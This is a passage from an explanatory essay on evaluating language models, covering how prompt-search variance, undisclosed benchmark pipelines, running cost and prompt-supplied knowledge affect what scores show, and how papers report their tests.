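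Luck in the search also affects a comparison twice, once for each model. If two models each have one run, and the runs vary as much as Hu and Tang's did on TREC, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points with 16 selection questions and about 3 points with 256. Error from the test questions would add to this. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the test conditions, especially when the budget is small.

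Repeating the prompt search makes the comparison more reliable. Suppose a buyer runs the search three times for each of two models, using 256 selection questions, and tests all the resulting prompts on the same 1,000 held-out questions. If exactly one model is right on 20% of those questions, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 1.4 points from the choice of questions and 1.6 from variation between searches, or 2.2 combined. A lead of 5 points would then be fairly convincing, but a lead of 2 points wouldn't be.

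### Product benchmarks in 2026

Developers still choose the pipelines for many of the scores they publish, and often reveal less about those pipelines than Google did in 2023. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, discusses a week in September when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Judged by the published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie thinks the truth is more complicated, because such scores often come with little information about the prompts, tools, sampling and surrounding software.

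These scores compare tuned products, but nobody knows how much tuning each one received. One developer may have spent a day on its pipeline and another a month. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that evaluations influence which systems people adopt, but that outsiders can't easily scrutinize them when the methods and code are private.

An independent leaderboard can have the same problem if it lets developers supply their own prompts. MTEB, which ranks models that convert text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, allows this. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated what a developer could gain. A model called bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt and all the other models used their default prompts. When the other models used their worst prompts instead, every model could reach first place, including the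 one that had been last. No developer can choose its rivals' prompts, so only the first result describes a realistic risk. That risk can arise without bad intent if one developer tunes its prompt and the others don't.

Independent testers can avoid this by doing the tuning themselves, which needn't be expensive. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. The 141 optimization runs and 24 baseline tests cost about $800, or around $5 each. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor before tuning but overtook both afterward.

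Some of the gains in that study may be due to chance, because it tested each optimizer for improvement at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If every combination of model and optimizer had three runs, there would be 47 combinations, and about two would pass the test by chance even if tuning did nothing. An undisclosed pipeline is a much larger problem. A leaderboard could publish a same-prompt score and a tuned score for each model, along with the search budget, so that buyers could use the score that matches their plans.

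### What each answer costs

An accuracy ranking is incomplete without the cost of running the pipeline. If a company expects to answer N questions with a tuned prompt, then:

cost per answer = running cost + search cost / N

In a busy product, the extra text in an optimized prompt soon costs more than the optimizer run that produced it. Aali and colleagues put the cost of a run at anywhere from a few cents to tens of dollars. In the first version of their study, MIPROv2's prompts were on average 1,694 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) longer than HELM's. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read, the extra text adds 0.17 cents to every answer, or about $100 over 60,000 answers. Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of each prompt, so the real figure could be lower.

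To decide whether a more expensive pipeline is worth it, a buyer can calculate:

cost of each additional right answer = extra cost per answer / gain in accuracy

Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 164 tokens to the prompt and up to 200 tokens of written reasoning, and raised average accuracy by 3.9 points. At the prices above, each additional right answer costs at most 3 cents. Switching to MIPROv2's prompt raised accuracy by another 0.1 points and cost about $1.50 for each additional right answer, and a gain that small could easily be zero. Aali and colleagues compared only the lengths of the prompts, which makes plain reasoning look cheaper than it is, because 200 written tokens cost as much as 1,000 prompt tokens at these prices.

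Google's MMLU pipeline would be far more expensive. If each of the 32 reasoned answers took 200 tokens, generating them alone would cost 3.2 cents per question. With a gain of 6 points, each additional right answer would then cost about 53 cents.

Tuning can change how much a model writes as well as how much it reads. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuning raised the cost of running every model except Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor. That model had been wordy, and the paper suggests that the new prompts made its reasoning more efficient. With the starting prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much as the two models it later overtook, so a buyer might have preferred it even if its score had stayed slightly lower than theirs.

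The same calculation works for choosing between models. Suppose one model gets 84% right at 0.2 cents per answer and another gets 88% right at 2 cents. Each additional right answer from the second model costs 45 cents. That is worth paying if every wrong answer leads to a $5 call to customer support, but not if the model is tagging old photographs.

A tuned prompt also has to be worth maintaining. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, which covered five tasks, tuned prompts raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 on the others. A company with 40 small tasks would therefore need about 40 prompt searches, and might have to repeat them whenever it changed models. For tasks that get only a few hundred questions a year, it may be better off choosing the model that does best with a plain prompt.

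## When the score supports a scientific claim

A company that tests models with its own prompt learns which model suits its product. But a scientific claim has to hold for readers who will never see the prompt, and an optimized score supports some scientific claims much better than others.

| Claim | Score that bears on it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Best case | One prompt that works on new questions is enough, unless the prompt itself supplies the ability |
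| The model cannot do X | Best case, after a thorough search | A single better prompt would refute the claim |
| The model does X by default | Typical | The claim describes what happens when nobody searches for a prompt |
| Model A is abler than model B | Best case after equal searches if "abler" means a higher limit, typical if it means better results in ordinary use | The two scores can rank the models differently |
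| The model does X as humans do | Neither is enough | Equal accuracy can come from different methods, so the pattern of errors has to match too, under conditions fair to both |

Claims about a model's default behavior are the easiest to get wrong when using an optimized prompt. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false statement in 3% of ordinary conversations, and a search finds a prompt under which it agrees 90% of the time. The default rate is 3%. The 90% rate shows what the model can do, which may matter for safety, but it is little help in predicting what most users will see.

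Claims that a model can or cannot do a task are both about its best-case performance. As with risk thresholds, a failure is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do the task than a success is that it can. If a model fails all 100 questions on a test, the 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is about 3%, but that limit applies only to the prompt the evaluator used.

### Competence and performance

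In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a person knows about a language, from performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. This distinction helps with interpreting failures. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped, but still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack the competence.

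*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should treat machines the way psychologists treat infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry that the toys will fall, but this is better explained by poor control of their hands than by ignorance of gravity, because babies stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface.

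The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. That result is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak.

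For a language model, the obstacle is often the format of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, one trained only to continue text, that can't answer a psychological test in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the right completion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a missing competence "auxiliary oversight". METR guards against the same mistake by sorting failures into spurious and real ones.

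Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such obstacles matter. They tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on a harder and an easier version of each task. In two reasoning tasks, the models had to either write the answer or just give it a higher probability than the alternatives. In two language tasks, they either asked the model a question about a text or measured the probabilities it assigned to the text itself.

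The less demanding versions generally gave better results, and the difference was larger for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training and found larger differences at the earlier stages.

A demanding test can exaggerate the difference in ability between two models. Suppose a small model can work out 80% of the answers and a large one 90%, but the small model follows the required format only 60% of the time and the large one 95%. If the two rates are independent for each model, the small model scores 48% and the large one 85.5%. The gap is 37.5 points, although the models differ by only 10 points in the ability the test is meant to measure.

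A model that gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer may still never write it. Most readers would take "the model can solve these problems" to mean that it produces solutions, so researchers should state when their claim rests on probabilities.

### Abilities that need a contrived prompt

Some researchers would hardly count an ability that appears only under a contrived prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. By these definitions, even the claim that a model can do X requires something like an average-prompt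 score.

The best argument for this view is that people base predictions on claims about ability. Someone who reads that a model can do long division will expect it to divide correctly in the middle of a tax question. If the model succeeds only with one peculiar instruction, that expectation will usually be wrong.

But an average doesn't show whether a model needs the right instruction or retraining, and this difference is crucial for a safety team. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls abilities "latent" if prompting can bring them out and "absent" if they require training. The two sides therefore disagree more about what "can" should mean than about the facts. A researcher can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the prompt, testing a few dozen rewordings of it, and reporting both the best score and how quickly the score falls as the wording changes.

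### Whether the prompt revealed the ability or supplied it

The harder problem is that a prompt can supply an ability the model seems to have already. Testing on held-out questions can't detect this, because a prompt that explains how to solve a type of problem also helps with new problems of that type.

The clearest demonstration involves BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Researchers tested its knowledge with sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and treated its accuracy as a lower bound on the facts it had stored. They then searched for prompts that would raise that bound. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, built an optimizer that raised accuracy from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. The optimizer tuned each prompt on up to 1,000 other facts of the same kind and could use lists of numbers, fed directly into the network, in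 place of words.

They then ran the same optimizer on a copy of the network with random weights, which contained no facts. The optimizer still found prompts that produced some correct answers. Most of these prompts made the network give the most common answer in the training facts. For questions about which continent a place is on, for example, the most common answer was Antarctica.

The training facts also contained subtler patterns that helped predict new test facts. A simple classifier trained only on the training facts got 24.6% of the test facts right, partly by learning that any organization with "football" in its name is likely to belong to FIFA.

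Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that simple models could predict from the training data from those they couldn't. The optimizer raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest. Weighting these gains by the number of facts in each group suggests that roughly 60% of the improvement came from the predictable ones. This is only a rough guide, because BERT may also have stored some of the predictable facts, and the other facts may contain patterns that the simple models missed.

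The 2023 survey *Give Me the Facts!* still described it as unclear whether optimized prompts improve results by leaking new knowledge into the model. Modern optimizers produce prompts in plain English, which makes it easier to see what a prompt contains but no easier to tell which part of it improves the results.

### A prompt that contains the method

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) closely examined one such prompt in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the task was Web of Lies, a set of puzzles in which people say whether others are lying and the solver must work out who tells the truth. Starting from a short default instruction, the optimizer produced a prompt with eight substantive sections, including advice on organizing the information and a long procedure for solving this type of puzzle.

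Melcer and colleagues removed one section of this prompt at a time and also tested each section alone. The section that made the difference told the model never to accept "unknown" as an answer too early, because these puzzles always have definite answers. Anyone reading the prompt would probably have concluded instead that it had taught the model how to solve the puzzles.

That statement is false, since "unknown" is correct in rare cases, but the model gave that answer far too often. The rule came from a second model that judged the answers during the search and had wrongly marked an "unknown" as a mistake. The prompt supplied a false claim about the test rather than a method for solving puzzles. If half the answers in a new set of puzzles were "unknown", a model that fully obeyed the rule couldn't score above 50%.

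The result would be harder to interpret if the gain came from a procedure in the prompt. Suppose a model names the correct weekday for 35% of dates when simply asked. An optimizer then finds a prompt with a complete formula and a table of numbers for the months, and accuracy on new dates rises to 92%. This shows that the model can carry out the formula. To find out whether it already had a method, a researcher could search for prompts that ask it to work step by step but don't supply a method. If the best such prompt reaches 85%, the model already had most of the ability. If it reaches 45%, the model has gained the other 47 points only with the formula in the prompt, although someone might still find a better prompt without it.

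*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, suggests reporting such results separately. It measures performance on a task without help, with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and with false ones. In the weekday example, the test with false answers could use a table with wrong numbers. If accuracy fell below 35%, the model would be relying on the table even where it could have done better without it.

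### Controls

Running the same optimizer on a weaker model is the practical version of the random-weights test. If a much weaker model also reaches 90% with its optimized prompt, the prompt probably accounts for most of the score. If only the stronger model's score rises, that is better evidence that the stronger model contributed something, although the weaker one may be unable to follow long instructions.

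Experiments should also control for the model that writes the prompts, because it may pass on knowledge that the tested model lacks. With 256 selection questions, Hu and Tang's 1.5B model reached about 35% on TREC when it wrote its own instructions and about 43% when a 14B model wrote them. A claim about the smaller model alone should rest on the 35% score.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the gain depends on the answers to the training questions. When Melcer and colleagues gave their optimizer wrong answers on a test of arithmetic with made-up operators, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Web of Lies, they found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three. They concluded that optimized prompts mostly help with format and general habits, such as reasoning before answering, and rarely include insights from particular questions.

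This is some evidence that those prompts revealed abilities instead of supplying them. But with 30 runs per condition, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and could easily have missed a small one. Wrong labels can also carry useful information. On Web of Lies, leaving out the answers did lower accuracy, perhaps because even a randomly chosen answer usually shows the optimizer that "unknown" was a mistake.

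A limit on prompt length restricts how much a prompt can supply. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows most clearly why a limit is needed. It proves that there is a single fixed Transformer, the type of network behind language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. For that network, a suitable prompt exists for every task a computer can do, so we learn nothing about the network from the fact that one exists for a particular task. The proof doesn't show that any trained model has this property, but it does show that a prompt can act as a program.

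If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt can carry at most about 330 bits of information, so it can encode the answers to at most about 330 yes-or-no questions. A 1,700-token prompt can carry about 28,000 bits. A 20-token limit allows a short formula but rules out long lists of answers and special cases.

New variants of the task show how far the ability extends. For the weekday prompt, a researcher could ask about dates in the older Julian calendar, which needs a slightly different formula. A model that can only follow the prompt's steps would get most of these dates wrong, while one with a more general ability might adapt the formula. The researcher should create the variants after the search has finished, so that the optimizer can't have tuned the prompt to them.

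### Equal effort for people

Claims that a model does something as well as people, or in the same way, require assessing people as carefully as the model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips.

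An optimizer can create the opposite bias. If it uses 1,280 scored answers to improve a model's instructions while people get one untested page, the comparison favors the model. A fair study would give people the same explanations and worked examples, let them practice with feedback, and improve their instructions through pilot tests. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task.

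Equal effort doesn't always mean identical conditions. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels and gave a meaningless striped pattern the seemingly bizarre label "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same kinds of labels, they agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

Other differences remain when the test is fair. Nine image-recognition networks of that period did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy. People and networks chose between the same two answers, so the list of labels couldn't explain the gap.

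### What "few-shot" left out

Researchers have previously mistaken the effects of a prompt search for a model's own ability. Around 2020, they began reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which they called few-shot learning. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that earlier studies had often used far more labeled examples to choose the prompt than the prompt itself contained.

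To estimate how much this mattered, they tested nine models, including the largest version of GPT-3, on 41 kinds of facts with an average of 12 prompts each. They chose a prompt using only the five examples, for instance by hiding one example at a time and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average and best prompts.

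Choosing a prompt this way was also unreliable. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average one. With GPT-3, the method picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

The winner's curse may explain part of the 5 to 7 points, because Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best prompt using the same test examples they scored it on. But their main point also holds for today's optimizers. If MIPROv2 uses 300 labeled questions to choose a prompt with three worked examples, the result shows what the model can do with 300 labeled questions, not that it learned the task from three.

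### What published papers report

Readers can apply these distinctions only if papers describe what they tested. In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often papers do this. From 112,303 candidate papers dated January 2022 to April 2026, they kept 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. A language model extracted the details, and two people checked its work on a sample.

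They compared each paper's best model with the best one available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this index. Papers fell further behind by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the dates of their tests. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper therefore lags behind the best models, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

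The figures on reporting are more troubling for anyone who wants to know what a score means:

| What the audit measured | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Abstract draws a conclusion about "AI" in general instead of the models tested | 52.5% |
| Abstract states whether reasoning was on, for models that offer it | 2.2% |
| Full text states whether reasoning was on, for models that offer it | 21.2% |
| Full text states whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
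| Full text gives the date of the tests | 18.4% |

The full-text figures come from the quarter of papers whose text the researchers could obtain. About 72% of these papers described their prompting strategy, but the audit didn't assess whether the strategy was good, so a paper could report everything on the list and still have used a poor prompt.

None of this shows that published negative results are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests with newer models, and they found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. But using an outdated model weakens negative claims more than positive ones. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, and it may also succeed where the older one failed with a plain prompt and no tools. The older model might also succeed with a better prompt.

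A paper that reports "AI cannot diagnose this disease" after testing one small model shows at most that this model failed under the conditions tested. To support a claim about the model itself, the researchers would have to turn on its reasoning, give it suitable tools, fix formatting problems and search for better prompts, then report how hard they searched. A claim about AI in general would require the same work on the best models available. It would also need a date, because the next release could make it false.
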